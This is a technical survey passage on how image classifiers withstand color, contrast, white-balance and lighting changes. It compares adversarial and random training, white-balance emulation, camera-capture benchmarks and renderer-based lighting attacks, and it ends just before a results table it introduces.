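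| Corruption | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, pixel-norm | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, pixel-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |

The brightness loss mostly reflects lower accuracy in general. The ResNet-50 with pixel-norm training classifies about 60 percent of unchanged photos correctly, roughly 15 points below the standard network, and its brightness score is 17 points lower. The losses on contrast and fog are larger than lower general accuracy would explain. Under the contrast corruption, the standard network keeps about half of its clean accuracy, while the pixel-norm network keeps an eighth.

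Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, suspected that the usual bounds were too large for training against common corruptions. With an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, their ResNet-18 averaged 73.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, slightly less than with standard training. With 1/255 it averaged 82.7 percent. An ℓ2 bound, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, did slightly better and worked best at 0.1. A change of that size, spread evenly over all 3,072 values of an image, would move each value by less than half of 1/255.

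The table gives their accuracies in percent for different ℓ2 bounds in training, with 0 standing for standard training.

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |

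Kireev and colleagues agree with Rusak and colleagues about contrast and fog but reach the opposite conclusion about average accuracy. Every perturbation bound they tried lowered accuracy on both contrast and fog. The best bound raised average accuracy by almost nine points but lowered accuracy on contrast by thirteen. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the best bound raised average accuracy by less than a point.

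Replacing the pixel norm with a measure of perceived difference still left accuracy low on contrast and fog. Kireev and colleagues developed a fast approximation of perceptual adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal activations as well as the image. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 84.1 percent, the best of their adversarial methods, but it reached only 62.6 percent on contrast and 76.7 percent on fog.

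### Why contrast and noise pull in opposite directions

Pixel noise is mostly high-frequency, or fine detail, while a brightness change is mostly low-frequency, or broad. A contrast change is also mostly low-frequency in most photos, because it moves broad light and dark areas toward the mean. Pixel-norm training mainly exposes a network to small, scattered changes, which would explain why it helps more with noise and pixelation than with brightness.

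That explains a missing gain but not a heavy loss, which probably has to do with faint edges. The contrast corruption shrinks every difference in the picture by the same factor, so a network must respond to faint edges as it would to strong ones. Training against noise makes a network ignore faint edges, since noise can create or erase them. With a bound of 8/255, an attacker can erase any edge of up to 16 steps by darkening the lighter side by 8 and lightening the darker side by 8. At the highest contrast severity in ImageNet-C, even an edge between black and white measures only 13 steps, so every edge in the picture is of the kind the network was trained to ignore.

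Fog fits this explanation. The yamle code adds a cloud pattern of strength $c$ to the image and then scales the result down. In a photo that contains some pure white, the scaling multiplies every difference between pixel values in the original scene by $1/(1+c)$. On ImageNet-C that factor falls from 0.4 at severity 1 to 0.25 at severity 5, so fog is partly a contrast corruption. On CIFAR-10-C the factor falls only from 0.83 to 0.4, which is milder than the contrast corruption there, and the standard network does better under fog. The brightness corruption preserves these differences until pixels reach white, and pixel-norm training harms accuracy under it far less.

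Random noise has a similar effect, so the worst-case search isn't the cause. When Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every training image, accuracy on contrast fell to 58.4 percent, lower than with adversarial training at their best bound. When they added it to only half the images, accuracy was 66.3 percent. AdvProp, which trains on both clean and adversarial images but normalizes their activations separately, scored 68.6 percent on contrast and 88.2 percent on fog, where it nearly matched standard training. On ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 had 39 percent accuracy on contrast both before and after training with noise on half its images. Keeping unchanged images in training appears to prevent much of the loss in accuracy.

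GAT starts from a pixel-norm network and adds pixel noise of up to 8/255. Its contrast training should help the network handle weak edges, but the noise training should work against this. A poor score on the contrast corruption would therefore not show that training on worst-case colors had failed.

### Has anyone tested worst-case color training?

No published test seems to isolate the effect of worst-case color training on these corruptions. Such a test would need separate scores for brightness, contrast and saturation, from networks that differ only in whether their training colors came from a worst-case search or random sampling. An average over all 15 corruptions can't replace these separate scores, for the reasons above.

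Several methods resemble adversarial color training, but none of them searches for harmful changes to color alone. *AugMax* (2021) builds on AugMix and searches for the most harmful way to mix randomly chosen alterations, which include more than color changes. AdA, from *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021), passes each training image through an image-to-image network and searches for small changes to the network's weights that raise the classifier's loss. The resulting image can differ from the original in color, texture and sharpness at once. *PRIME* (2021) uses smooth color maps much like the functions in ReColorAdv, but it draws them at random instead of searching for harmful ones, and it combines them with random filters and distortions.

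Rusak and colleagues compared training on random distortions with training on distortions found by a search, though they used noise rather than color changes. They trained one ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise and another on noise from a small generator network, which kept adjusting the noise distribution to raise the classifier's loss. Excluding the benchmark's noise corruptions, the first averaged 47.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet-C and the second 47.7 percent. On the contrast corruption, they scored 39 and 43 percent.

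Even this small advantage may come from replaying old noise rather than from the search itself. The second network also trained on noise that the generator had produced earlier in training. Without that replay, it averaged 46.5 percent and scored 39 on contrast, no better than with Gaussian noise. The variety of the noise seems to have mattered at least as much as its difficulty. If color works the same way, a wide range of random color changes could provide most of the benefit.

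An experiment on color could settle the question as follows:

1. Take one standard network as the starting point for all training runs, and define a family of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast changes. Leave out rotation and pixel noise.
2. Train one network on random draws from the family and another on the worst case from a thorough search within the same bounds. Give both the same share of unchanged images.
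3. Train a third network on random draws for as long as the second one's training takes, so that extra computation can't explain a difference.
4. Test all of them, and the starting network after equally long standard training, on each corruption at each severity. Report settings inside and outside the trained bounds separately.
5. Train a reference network on each test corruption and calculate what share of its gain the color-trained networks achieve.
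6. Repeat every run with several random seeds.

The severities just outside the bounds are the most informative. If the worst-case network beats both random networks there, the search has produced robustness that extends beyond the family of changes used in training, whereas a win only inside the bounds means the network has merely learned that family more thoroughly. The tester should also add darkening and hue shifts, which the benchmarks lack. For ImageNet, three corruptions at five severities require 750,000 forward passes per network, which is little computation compared with training.

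Small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. An accuracy near 50 percent on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a standard error of half a percentage point. Averaged over all corruptions, the accuracy of Kireev and colleagues' perceptual method varied by about 0.2 points between seeds, but accuracy on single corruptions may well vary more.

### Where large models stand

Standard training on more data or with a larger network might make special color training unnecessary. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tests 36 models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests include ImageNet-C and random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness. The paper's brightness formula adds between 0.3 and 1.7 to every pixel value, which would turn most photos white, so the real offset was presumably between −0.7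 and 0.7.

The table shows what percentage of the photos that each model had classified correctly it got wrong after one random change.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training images (millions) | Hue | Saturation | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 26 | 1.2 | 14.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B-32 | 151 | 2,000 | 23.9 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 19.5 |
| SwinV2-L | 198 | 14 | 6.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
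| SigLIP2-SO400 | 1,136 | 22,000 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| DINOv2-S | 23 | 142 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 8.7 |
| DINOv2-G | 1,140 | 142 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

The best models rarely fail this test. DINOv2-G, trained on a curated collection of unlabeled photos, fails on about one photo in fifty after a random hue shift. However, the test applies a single random shift to each photo and does not search for the worst case.

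Failure rates for contrast depend heavily on how a test defines it. ResNet50 fails on 2.8 percent of photos in the contrast column, while the standard ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested loses about half its correct answers on ImageNet-C's contrast corruption. The 2025 study used a somewhat more accurate ResNet50, but the main reason for the gap is surely the way each test changes contrast. The 2025 study multiplies pixel values by random factors, and only one in six is below 0.4, the mildest factor on ImageNet-C.

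In these tests, more training data did little to reduce failures on color changes. CLIP ViT-B-32 was trained on over a thousand times as many images as ResNet50 but fails more often on every color change, though it is at a disadvantage because it matches photos to written class names without having trained on ImageNet's labels. A fairer comparison is between two versions of BEiTv2, another vision model, only one of which had extra training on a larger set of ImageNet photos. Their failure rates were 7.7 and 7.9 percent for hue and 5.8 and 5.5 percent for brightness, so the extra photos made almost no difference on these changes. On ImageNet-C, the version with the extra photos failed noticeably less often.

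Size has a clearer effect, at least within the DINOv2 family. Failures under random hue shifts fell from 7.0 percent for the smallest model to 4.3, 2.5 and 2.1 percent for successively larger ones, all trained on the same data. Across all models and all six kinds of test, most of which have nothing to do with color, the 2025 study estimates that ten times as many parameters lower the failure rate by 12.5 points and ten times as much data by 0.5 points. In tests by Wang and colleagues, however, corruption robustness didn't reliably grow with model or data size, and they consider the gains of large models negligible for the computation they require. The 2025 results also include exceptions. Of two vision transformers with the same training data, the one with 307 million parameters failed on 19.4 percent of photos after a hue shift and the one with 88 million on 16.8 percent.

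None of the 36 models trained on worst-case recolorings, but the study did fine-tune ResNet50 on photos overlaid with colored geometric patterns. The fine-tuned networks performed well on patterns with new shapes and sizes but worse on patterns with new colors. Training with two color schemes instead of one reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

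## Testing on camera white-balance errors

The benchmark corruptions apply a known formula to a finished image, whereas a white-balance error happens earlier, when the camera misjudges the color of the light and leaves a blue or orange cast over the photo. Afifi and Brown point out in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (2019) that people usually throw such photos away. Collections gathered from the web therefore contain few of them, so networks are rarely trained on images with color casts.

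### Why scaling the channels doesn't undo the error

Someone with the raw file (the sensor's values before processing) can undo a wrong white balance by rescaling the three color channels. In a finished image, the processing steps applied after white balance interfere with this correction, some more than others.

The screen encoding does little harm because it is close to a pure power curve. Under such a curve, halving the light always multiplies the encoded value by the same factor, so one number per channel could still correct the whole picture. The harm comes from color tables, tone curves, clipping and matrices that mix the channels. The camera picks one of its matrices based on its estimate of the light, as Afifi and Brown explain, so a wrong estimate can also lead to a wrong matrix.

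Suppose a matrix computes the final blue value as 1.5 times blue minus 0.5 times green, which leaves grays unchanged. The table shows what happens if a wrong white balance halves the blue signal first.

| Pixel | Green | Blue | Final blue, correct | Final blue, signal halved | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
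| Yellow | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | none |

Multiplying the final blue values by 4 corrects the gray pixel but gives the blue pixel a value of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The yellow pixel's blue value falls below zero, so the camera stores 0, and no factor can recover the original value.

### An emulator for white-balance errors

With raw files, anyone could render labeled photos with a wrong white balance, but datasets such as ImageNet contain only finished images. Afifi and Brown therefore learned what the errors look like from other photos. Their emulator works as follows:

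1. Collect 1,797 correctly balanced photos, each with ten other renderings of the same raw file. These use five color temperatures (2850, 3800, 5500, 6500 and 7500 K) and two photo styles.
2. For each of the ten renderings, fit a function that turns the correct colors into the rendered ones.
3. Given a new photo, summarize its color histogram in 55 numbers and find the 25 collected photos with the most similar histograms.
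4. Average the functions of those 25 photos, giving the closest ones the most weight, and apply the result to every pixel.

Color temperature describes the color of light, from the orange of an incandescent bulb (about 2850 K) to the blue of open shade (about 7500 K). A camera with its white balance set for incandescent light removes orange, so a daylight photo taken with that setting comes out blue.

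The fitted functions are polynomials with nine terms:

$$x' = \sum_{j=1}^{25} \alpha_j M_j\, \varphi(x), \qquad \varphi(x) = (R,\, G,\, B,\, RG,\, RB,\, GB,\, R^2,\, G^2,\, B^2)$$

Here $x = (R, G, B)$ is the color of a pixel, $M_j$ is the 3-by-9 matrix fitted to the $j$-th similar photo, and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. The squares and products let the function approximate tone curves and color tables, which a matrix acting on $R$, $G$ and $B$ alone could not. The weights are proportional to $\exp(-d_j^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d_j$ is the distance between the histogram summaries and $\sigma$ is 0.25. A photo at distance 0.5 therefore gets about a seventh the weight of one at distance 0.1.

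The emulation is close but not exact. In one example photo, its colors differed from those of a real rendering by 3.2 to 4.7 on the ΔE 2000 scale, where 1 is roughly the smallest difference people notice.

### What the errors cost

Afifi and Brown made ten versions of every color photo in ImageNet's validation set, using five white-balance temperatures, and tested six networks on them, from AlexNet to ResNet-101. Accuracy fell by 10.2 to 11.2 points on average. One of the five temperatures is usually close to the correct one, so the average includes some very mild changes. If those caused no extra errors, the other four temperatures lowered accuracy by about 13 to 14 points. Networks that label every pixel of a scene lost only about 2.5 points of pixel accuracy.

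Afifi and Brown compared remedies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because retraining on ten versions of every ImageNet photo would have taken too much computation. They fine-tuned AlexNet on the original photos, on photos corrected by automatic white balancing, or on the originals plus ten altered copies of each. One alteration, RGB jitter, adds a random offset to each color channel. Another, HSV jitter, shifts the hue and multiplies saturation and value by random factors. The table gives accuracy in percent.

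| Training photos | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, emulated errors | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, emulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.3 | 79.7 | 76.8 | 52.6 |
| Corrected | 93.2 | 81.1 | 75.7 | 54.3 |
| With HSV jitter | 92.3 | 86.4 | 72.2 | 61.3 |
| With RGB jitter | 92.2 | 87.2 | 72.3 | 64.5 |
| With emulated errors | 92.6 | 88.9 | 73.5 | 67.0 |

Training on emulated errors gave the largest gain, but RGB jitter gave 82 percent of that gain on CIFAR-10 and 83 percent on CIFAR-100, although it often produces colors that no camera would. Afifi and Brown tried several jitter strengths and kept the best, which is drastic. Its offsets have a standard deviation of 0.6, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, so clipping must have removed much of the detail in many copies.

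Training with emulated errors lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 photos by 3.3 points, and training with either kind of jitter lowered it by about 4.5. Part of this loss may come from the training schedule. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so those with ten extra copies of each photo made only a tenth as many passes through their data.

On CIFAR-100, training with emulated white-balance errors raises accuracy by 14.4 points on photos with color casts and lowers it by 3.3 points on the rest. It therefore raises overall accuracy if more than about 19 percent of photos have casts like the emulated ones. On CIFAR-10, the threshold is about 7 percent.

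### Photos rendered from raw files

The comparison above favors emulated errors, as Afifi and Brown acknowledge, because the same emulator produced the training and test images. For a fairer test, they rendered 518 raw files showing CIFAR-10 objects in Adobe's raw converter, using different color temperatures and two styles to produce 15,098 images. They also rendered a set with automatic white balance and removed any photos with a visible color cast. The last column of the table gives accuracy on the varied images after the white-balance corrector processed them.

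| Training photos | Automatic white balance | Varied white balance | Difference | Varied, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 73.4 | 5.8 | 77.2 |
| Corrected | 78.4 | 75.7 | 2.7 | 78.4 |
| With HSV jitter | 79.0 | 77.1 | 1.9 | 77.9 |
| With RGB jitter | 79.1 | 77.9 | 1.2 | 78.3 |
| With emulated errors | 79.9 | 78.8 | 1.1 | 78.7 |

Training on emulated errors still gives the highest accuracy, but its lead over RGB jitter has shrunk from 1.7 points to 0.9. Most of the remaining lead is unrelated to color casts, since the network trained on emulated errors is already 0.8 points ahead under automatic white balance. Casts lower its accuracy by 1.1 points, compared with 1.2 for the network trained with RGB jitter. On CIFAR-10 test images made with the emulator, the corresponding losses were 3.7 and 5.0 points. The advantage of emulator training against casts therefore nearly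 disappears when the test images are not made with the emulator.

Afifi and Brown found a similar pattern in SmallNet, a small network they trained from scratch. Color casts lowered its accuracy by 6.3 points after ordinary training, but did not lower it after training with either RGB jitter or emulated white-balance errors.

The 15,098 test images come from only 518 files, so the standard error of a single accuracy could be almost two points, and small differences mean little. Comparisons between networks on the same images are more precise. The test also isn't fully independent of the emulator, since one of the emulator's two styles is Adobe's.

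*Planckian Jitter* describes a simpler way to make realistic color casts. It uses Planck's law to compute the color of a glowing body at a random temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 K, then multiplies the channels of the finished image by that color. A real white-balance error is not such a simple scaling by the time the image is finished, because the camera processes the image further after white balancing. Networks that learned their features with these casts had stable accuracy from 4,000 to 14,000 K, while those that used the usual color jitter became less accurate as the light moved away from white. However, the casts in the test images came from the same formula as those in the training images.

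Realistic color changes also did less to make the network learn shapes. In contrastive training on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 47.3 percent with Planckian jitter and 59.9 percent with the usual jitter, which includes random conversion to grayscale. On small versions of the Flowers-102 photos, Planckian jitter did better, with 42.8 percent accuracy compared with 36.5 for no color changes and 30.0 for the usual jitter. The paper's text attributes the 12.75-point gain to dropping color changes, but its table shows that dropping them alone raises accuracy by only about half as much.

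### How large is a cast?

A mid-gray pixel with an encoded value of 0.50 in every channel has a linear intensity of 0.214. If a wrong white balance halves the blue signal to 0.107, the sRGB formula encodes it as 0.36 (ignoring the camera's other color processing). The blue value falls by 0.14, or 36 steps on the 255-step scale. The usual pixel-norm bound allows 8 steps, and the RGB version of ReColorAdv allows 0.1, or about 25.

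The mapping is still smooth. The same cast shifts a blue value of 0.1 by 0.04 and a value of 1 by 0.26, and the shift grows steadily in between. ReColorAdv searches for this kind of function, but this one exceeds the 0.1 bound. Within that bound, a cast can remove up to 38 percent of the blue light from a mid-gray pixel but only 21 percent from a white one. Training at that bound may therefore include mild casts, but not a strong one on a photo that contains white.

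The other families differ in how well they can reproduce the tint that a white-balance error gives a gray wall. Generalized adversarial training can barely tint the wall, because only its pixel noise changes a gray pixel's three channels by different amounts. The color-shift attack can tint it but distorts other colors in ways that a cast does not. Separate curves for each channel, as in ACE, can reproduce a cast that affects each channel independently, but not the mixing between channels that a camera's matrices add.

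HSV jitter can't tint gray either, because it only multiplies saturation, which is zero for gray. Yet training on it achieved 69 percent of the gain from training on emulated errors in the raw-file test. Training on a family of color changes can evidently help against casts even if the family contains none. RGB jitter can tint gray, which may be why it did better.

### No test of worst-case color training

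All of these training methods draw their color changes at random. There seems to be no published test of how a network trained on worst-case recolorings handles white-balance errors. Laidlaw and Feizi, for example, tested their networks only against other attacks. The gray-wall comparison suggests ReColorAdv training should help with mild color casts, but nobody has measured how much it helps or whether it beats RGB jitter.

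Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, came closest with a worst-case search over camera settings. They wrote the processing of a raw file as seven steps that a program can differentiate, including white balance, color correction and gamma. They then searched for settings $\tilde\theta$ that would make a classifier of white blood cells fail:

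$$\min_{\tilde\theta}\; \lambda\, \lVert V - \tilde V \rVert_2^2 \;-\; L(\tilde V, Y)$$

Here $V$ is the set of images under the normal settings, $\tilde V$ the same images under the new ones, $Y$ their labels and $L$ the classifier's loss. A large $\lambda$ keeps the new images close to the normal ones. Unlike the attacks described so far, this search optimizes one group of settings for all images, as if a laboratory had replaced its camera. With a small $\lambda$, the most harmful single steps were denoising and correcting the black level, a constant offset in the sensor's values; white balance was less harmful. Oala and colleagues used the search to find weaknesses and did not train the classifier to withstand them.

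*Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* trains networks with adversarial changes, but the changes affect only brightness, and the networks estimate the color of the light rather than classify images.

In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022), networks with pixel-norm adversarial training lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when the contours in images were colored, and their loss varied more from color to color. A colored contour is very different from a color cast, so this result only weakly suggests that pixel-norm training might make networks more vulnerable to casts.

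The missing experiment would be cheap, because color temperature is a single parameter. Afifi and Brown, in *Deep White-Balance Editing*, produce any temperature $t$ between 2850 and 7500 K by blending the renderings for those two settings. The 2850 K version gets the weight

$$b = \frac{1/t - 1/7500}{1/2850 - 1/7500}$$

and the other version gets the rest. For 3500 K, the blend is 70 percent of the first and 30 percent of the second. A trainer could try twenty temperatures per photo with forward passes alone, train on the one with the highest loss, and compare the result with training on random temperatures.

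Such a search has little room to improve average accuracy, since color casts lower AlexNet's accuracy by only 1.2 points when it is trained with RGB jitter. It might do more to raise the share of photos that a network classifies correctly at every color temperature, which Afifi and Brown don't report.

### Exposure and other camera settings

More recent benchmarks are built by rephotographing images with a real camera instead of altering the files. Baek, Park and colleagues built ImageNet-ES (*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, 2024) by showing 2,000 photos on a screen and taking 202,000 pictures of them. They switched the room lights on and off and varied shutter speed, aperture (the width of the lens opening) and ISO (the sensor's sensitivity). They did not vary white balance, so the benchmark mainly tests exposure, noise and blur.

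The table shows how a ResNet-50 performed after fine-tuning with different additions. "Basic changes" are color jitter, inverting bright pixels, and reducing the number of color levels. DeepAugment, like AugMix, is a method for making varied training images.

| Added in training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Basic changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
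| Basic changes, AugMix, DeepAugment | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Real captures | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Real captures and all the others | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruption benchmark by almost six points over basic image changes alone, but slightly lowered it on real captures. Progress on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence of robustness to camera settings. Training on real captures helped most, though they came from the same room, screen and camera as the test images.

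Oala and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Switching between twelve methods of processing raw files lowered their cell classifier's average accuracy from 82 to 80 percent, while benchmark corruptions lowered it to 55 percent. None of the three best training set-ups under one test was among the three best under the other. The processing methods differed in sharpening, denoising and the reconstruction of full-color pixels, but not in white balance.

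*Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which uses six lighting settings and printed photos instead of a screen. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), by the dataset's creators, Baek, Han and colleagues, proposes changing the camera settings instead of the network. The method, Lens, photographs a scene with up to 27 settings and keeps the picture on which the classifier is most confident. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.6 percent with automatic exposure to 43.3 percent.

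That gain may depend on how the benchmark's photos were taken. Lens no longer beat automatic exposure when *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) repeated the procedure with another camera and lens. In the original benchmark, the automatic shots often look dark where the object is, which would make automatic exposure an easy baseline to beat.

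The features of vision networks also encode camera settings. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) describes simple classifiers that predict ISO, shutter speed and aperture on ImageNet-ES from these features. The settings vary widely in the benchmark, with ISO ranging from 200 to 12,800, so the differences are easy to detect.

Large vision-language models are sensitive to much smaller changes. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested them on science questions with pictures. Slight exposure shifts changed 9.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 21.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, although both models answered more than 90 percent of the original questions correctly. The shifts changed 47.6 and 62.4 percent of the answers from two smaller open models. Some changes correct a mistake.

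Jung and colleagues also studied white-balance shifts and a repair that weakens part of the model's internal activity when the model is unsure of the next word. With Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the smaller models, the repair restored 64.2 percent of the answers that the shifts had changed. But it preserved only 84.1 percent of the answers that the shifts had not changed, so it would do more harm than good when the shifts change few answers.

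### Correcting the photo before classifying it

The other remedy is to remove the color cast before the photo reaches the classifier. In the raw-file test, correction without retraining raised the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy from 73.4 to 77.2 percent, recovering about two-thirds of the accuracy lost relative to automatic white balance. Correcting the training photos as well raised accuracy to 78.4 percent, close to the 78.8 percent from training on emulated errors. Combining the two remedies gave no further gain, as the network trained on emulated errors scored 78.7 percent with correction.

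The corrector used in that test works like the emulator in reverse, finding photos with similar colors and averaging the polynomials that correct them. *Deep White-Balance Editing* replaces the search with a neural network, which takes about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor for a 12-megapixel photo. On photos from cameras outside the training set, the average ΔE 2000 error was 4.9 with the network and 5.6 with the search. The better of two methods that scale the channels left an error of 10.7, even after undoing the screen encoding. Part of that error comes from wrong guesses about the light rather than from the scaling.

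An error of 4.9 is still visible, and the usual tests don't measure how much it affects a classifier. *Perception-Inspired Color Space Design for Photo White Balance Editing* (2025) uses the same collections of rendered photos and also scores corrections by their distance from a reference image. Another problem is that a corrector's estimate of the light's color can change when a photo only gets brighter, although it should stay the same. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) addresses this weakness.

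Correction has a clearer advantage when the network's output depends on color. *Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models* (2025) compares remedies for networks that estimate a scene's lighting, using photos taken at several white-balance settings. Correcting only the test photos worked best, while color augmentation made the estimated colors less accurate than using no remedy. A network that learns to ignore color casts can still recognize objects, but it loses information it needs to estimate the color of a light.

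## Testing under changed lighting and shadows

A wrong white balance tints a whole photo, but moving a lamp brightens surfaces that now face it, darkens those that now face away, and shifts shadows. A pixel's new color then depends on the shape of the scene around it as well as on its old color.

### Two sides of one box

A matte surface, such as cardboard or plaster, scatters light equally in all directions. Its brightness under a single distant lamp follows the cosine law:

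$$I = \rho\,E\,\max(\cos\theta,\,0)$$

Here $\rho$ is the fraction of light the surface reflects, $E$ is the strength of the lamp, and $\theta$ is the angle between the direction to the lamp and a line perpendicular to the surface. The formula takes a maximum because a surface turned away from the lamp gets no light from it.

Suppose a cardboard box has $\rho = 0.5$ and two visible sides that meet at a right angle. A lamp of strength 1 first shines straight at the edge between them, then moves 30 degrees to the left.

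| | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp in front: angle | 45° | 45° |
| Lamp in front: pixel value | 160 | 160 |
| Lamp to the left: angle | 15° | 75° |
| Lamp to the left: pixel value | 185 | 101 |

Both sides of the box start at 160 and end 84 steps apart, so no color-mapping function could produce this change. The change also creates a strong edge where the picture had none. An object between the lamp and the box would cast a shadow, which would add more edges.

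### Searching for light through a renderer

*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) presents a renderer, a program that computes a picture from 3D shapes, materials and lights. This renderer also computes how every pixel responds to a small change in the lighting, which makes it possible to use gradients to search for lighting that fools a classifier.

They describe the light arriving from all directions as a weighted sum of spherical harmonics, a standard set of patterns on a sphere. The first pattern is uniform, the next three vary from one side of the sphere to the other, and later ones are finer. With this kind of lighting, the cosine law becomes

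$$I = \rho \sum_{l=0}^{6}\,\sum_{m=-l}^{l} A_l\,U_{l,m}\,Y_{l,m}(n)$$

where $n$ is the direction the surface faces, $Y_{l,m}$ are the patterns and $U_{l,m}$ their weights. The weights are the attacker's parameters, 49 for each color channel or 147 in all. The constants $A_l$ are about 3.14, 2.09, 0.79, 0, −0.13, 0 and 0.05, so a matte surface blurs the light heavily. The patterns with $l=3$ and $l=5$ have no effect at all, which leaves 93 weights that do anything. The first nine patterns are enough to get the brightness of a matte object right to within about 1 percent.

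With only the uniform pattern and one side-to-side pattern, the light on a surface is $a + b\,n_x$, where $n_x$ is 1 for a surface facing right and −1 for one facing left. If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.2, the surface facing right gets 0.7 and the one facing left gets 0.3. Changing $b$ to −0.2 swaps the two values.

The picture is a linear function of the lighting weights, so each pixel's slope with respect to each weight is constant, and only the classifier makes the search difficult. The search usually took fewer than ten steps, or a few seconds. Light that Liu and colleagues optimized against one ResNet also fooled other networks, from 43.5 percent of the time for DenseNet to 81.2 percent for AlexNet. Light optimized for five camera positions fooled the ResNet from 64.2 percent of positions the search hadn't used. When they limited the light to what the sun and sky can produce, with two angles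 for the sun and one number for haze, lighting that fooled the classifier still existed but was harder to find.

The renderer assumes matte materials and distant light sources. It models only light that travels directly from a source to a surface and then to the camera, so its images contain no cast shadows.

### Training on adversarially lit oranges

Liu and colleagues then trained networks under such light and tested them on real photographs, which few studies of adversarial color or light have done. They trained some networks only on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photos in 100 classes. For others, they added 100 renderings of oranges under either random or adversarial light. They renewed the renderings in every epoch, so the adversarial light adapted to the network as it trained. To test the networks, they took 500 photos of real oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns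 of light on the fruit.

The networks trained without renderings classified 4.6 percent of the test photos correctly. Training with renderings under random light raised this to 40.4 percent, and using adversarial light raised it to 65.8 percent. Each figure is an average over five networks. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images was about 77 percent in all three cases.

The 25-point gain over random light is large, but it may not come from handling changes in lighting better, because all the renderings and test photos showed oranges. A network that answered "orange" for every picture taken in that laboratory would have scored 100 percent. Adversarial training pushes a network toward that answer, because it selects renderings that the network would have called something else and labels them "orange". Testing the network on photos of lemons and tennis balls under the same projector would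 measure this bias toward "orange".

The random and adversarial lights also covered different ranges, so some of the gain could come from the range rather than the search. Random light changed each weight by up to 0.5, while the search was limited only by its maximum of 30 steps of size 0.05.

The 4.6 percent baseline suggests that the laboratory photos differed from CIFAR-100 in more than lighting. The renderings had plain gray backgrounds, like many CIFAR-100 pictures, and came from detailed 3D models. Simply training on more images of oranges like these may explain much of the 36-point gain from random lighting.

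### Real scenes under 25 lights

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, made a better-controlled comparison. They used a collection of about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights. Instead of modeling the physics, they trained a generator to imitate the changes:

1. Pick two photos of the same scene under different lights.
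2. Have one network summarize the difference between them in a code of 256 numbers.
3. Have a second network reconstruct the second photo from the first photo and the code.
4. After training, apply new codes to a photo to relight it.

The perturbation family is the set of pictures the generator makes from codes within a given radius of the center. A radius of 7.35 covers half of the real lighting changes, 8.81 covers three-quarters, and 17 covers practically all of them.

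The generator can only approximate real lighting changes. The best code reproduced a real photo with a mean squared error of 0.006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical error is about 20 steps on the 255-step scale, more than twice the usual pixel-norm bound. Wong and Kolter proved that a well-trained generator of this type comes close to the real changes and makes them likely in random draws, but how close it comes depends on how well it is trained.

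The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric, plastic or paper. The table gives percent accuracy on 30 scenes held out from training, first on real photos under the different lights, then under a worst-case search over the codes.

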